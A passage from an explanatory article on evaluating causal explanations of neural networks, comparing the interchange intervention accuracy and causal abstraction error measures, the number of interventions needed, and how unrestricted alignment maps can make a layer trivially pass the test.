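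One study compared more than thirty measures for judging explanations. A good measure should give an error of at most 0.10 to a valid explanation and at least 0.15 to an invalid one. Causal measures did best, while measures of how well an explanation matches ordinary outputs, or how much information it captures, were unreliable.

Méloux and colleagues also planted six subtle failures, which were invisible in ordinary runs or appeared only under particular interventions. IIA detected two of them. Their own measure, causal abstraction error (CAE), detected all six. It averages the distance between the two sides of the equation that defines constructive abstraction:

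$$\mathrm{CAE} = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[D\big(H_{\omega(i)},\; \tau(L_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the algorithm's result and the low-level system's translated result. Unlike IIA, CAE can cover intermediate variables as well as outputs. It also adds noise to the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Without this noise, CAE missed two of the six failures.

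About 30 interventions were enough to detect most invalid explanations, although the gas needed more. Rarer mistakes take more interventions to find, and the number needed grows in proportion to $1/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of inputs on which the explanation is wrong.

IIA did poorly even with hand-built maps, so flexible maps don't explain all of its weaknesses. But the same researchers designed both the failures and the winning measure, and failures planted by someone else would be a fairer test. The experiment also provides little evidence about which maps to allow. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE doesn't by itself exclude maps contrived to pass it.

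Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality on a countable set of inputs, and one of its layers gives every input its own hidden state. An unrestricted map can then align that layer with the tree algorithm. It gives the first two coordinates the same sign for every possible hidden state that makes the later layers output True, and opposite signs for every state that makes them output False. Because the network answers every input correctly, the map can also match the two signs to $E_1$ and $E_2$ for states that real inputs produce, with a positive sign for True. The map can be made invertible because both groups of states are uncountable.

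The output now depends only on whether the two signs agree, just as the tree's output depends only on whether $E_1$ and $E_2$ agree. CAE for this layer is therefore zero, even if the test uses values that no input produces and adds noise to all the other coordinates.
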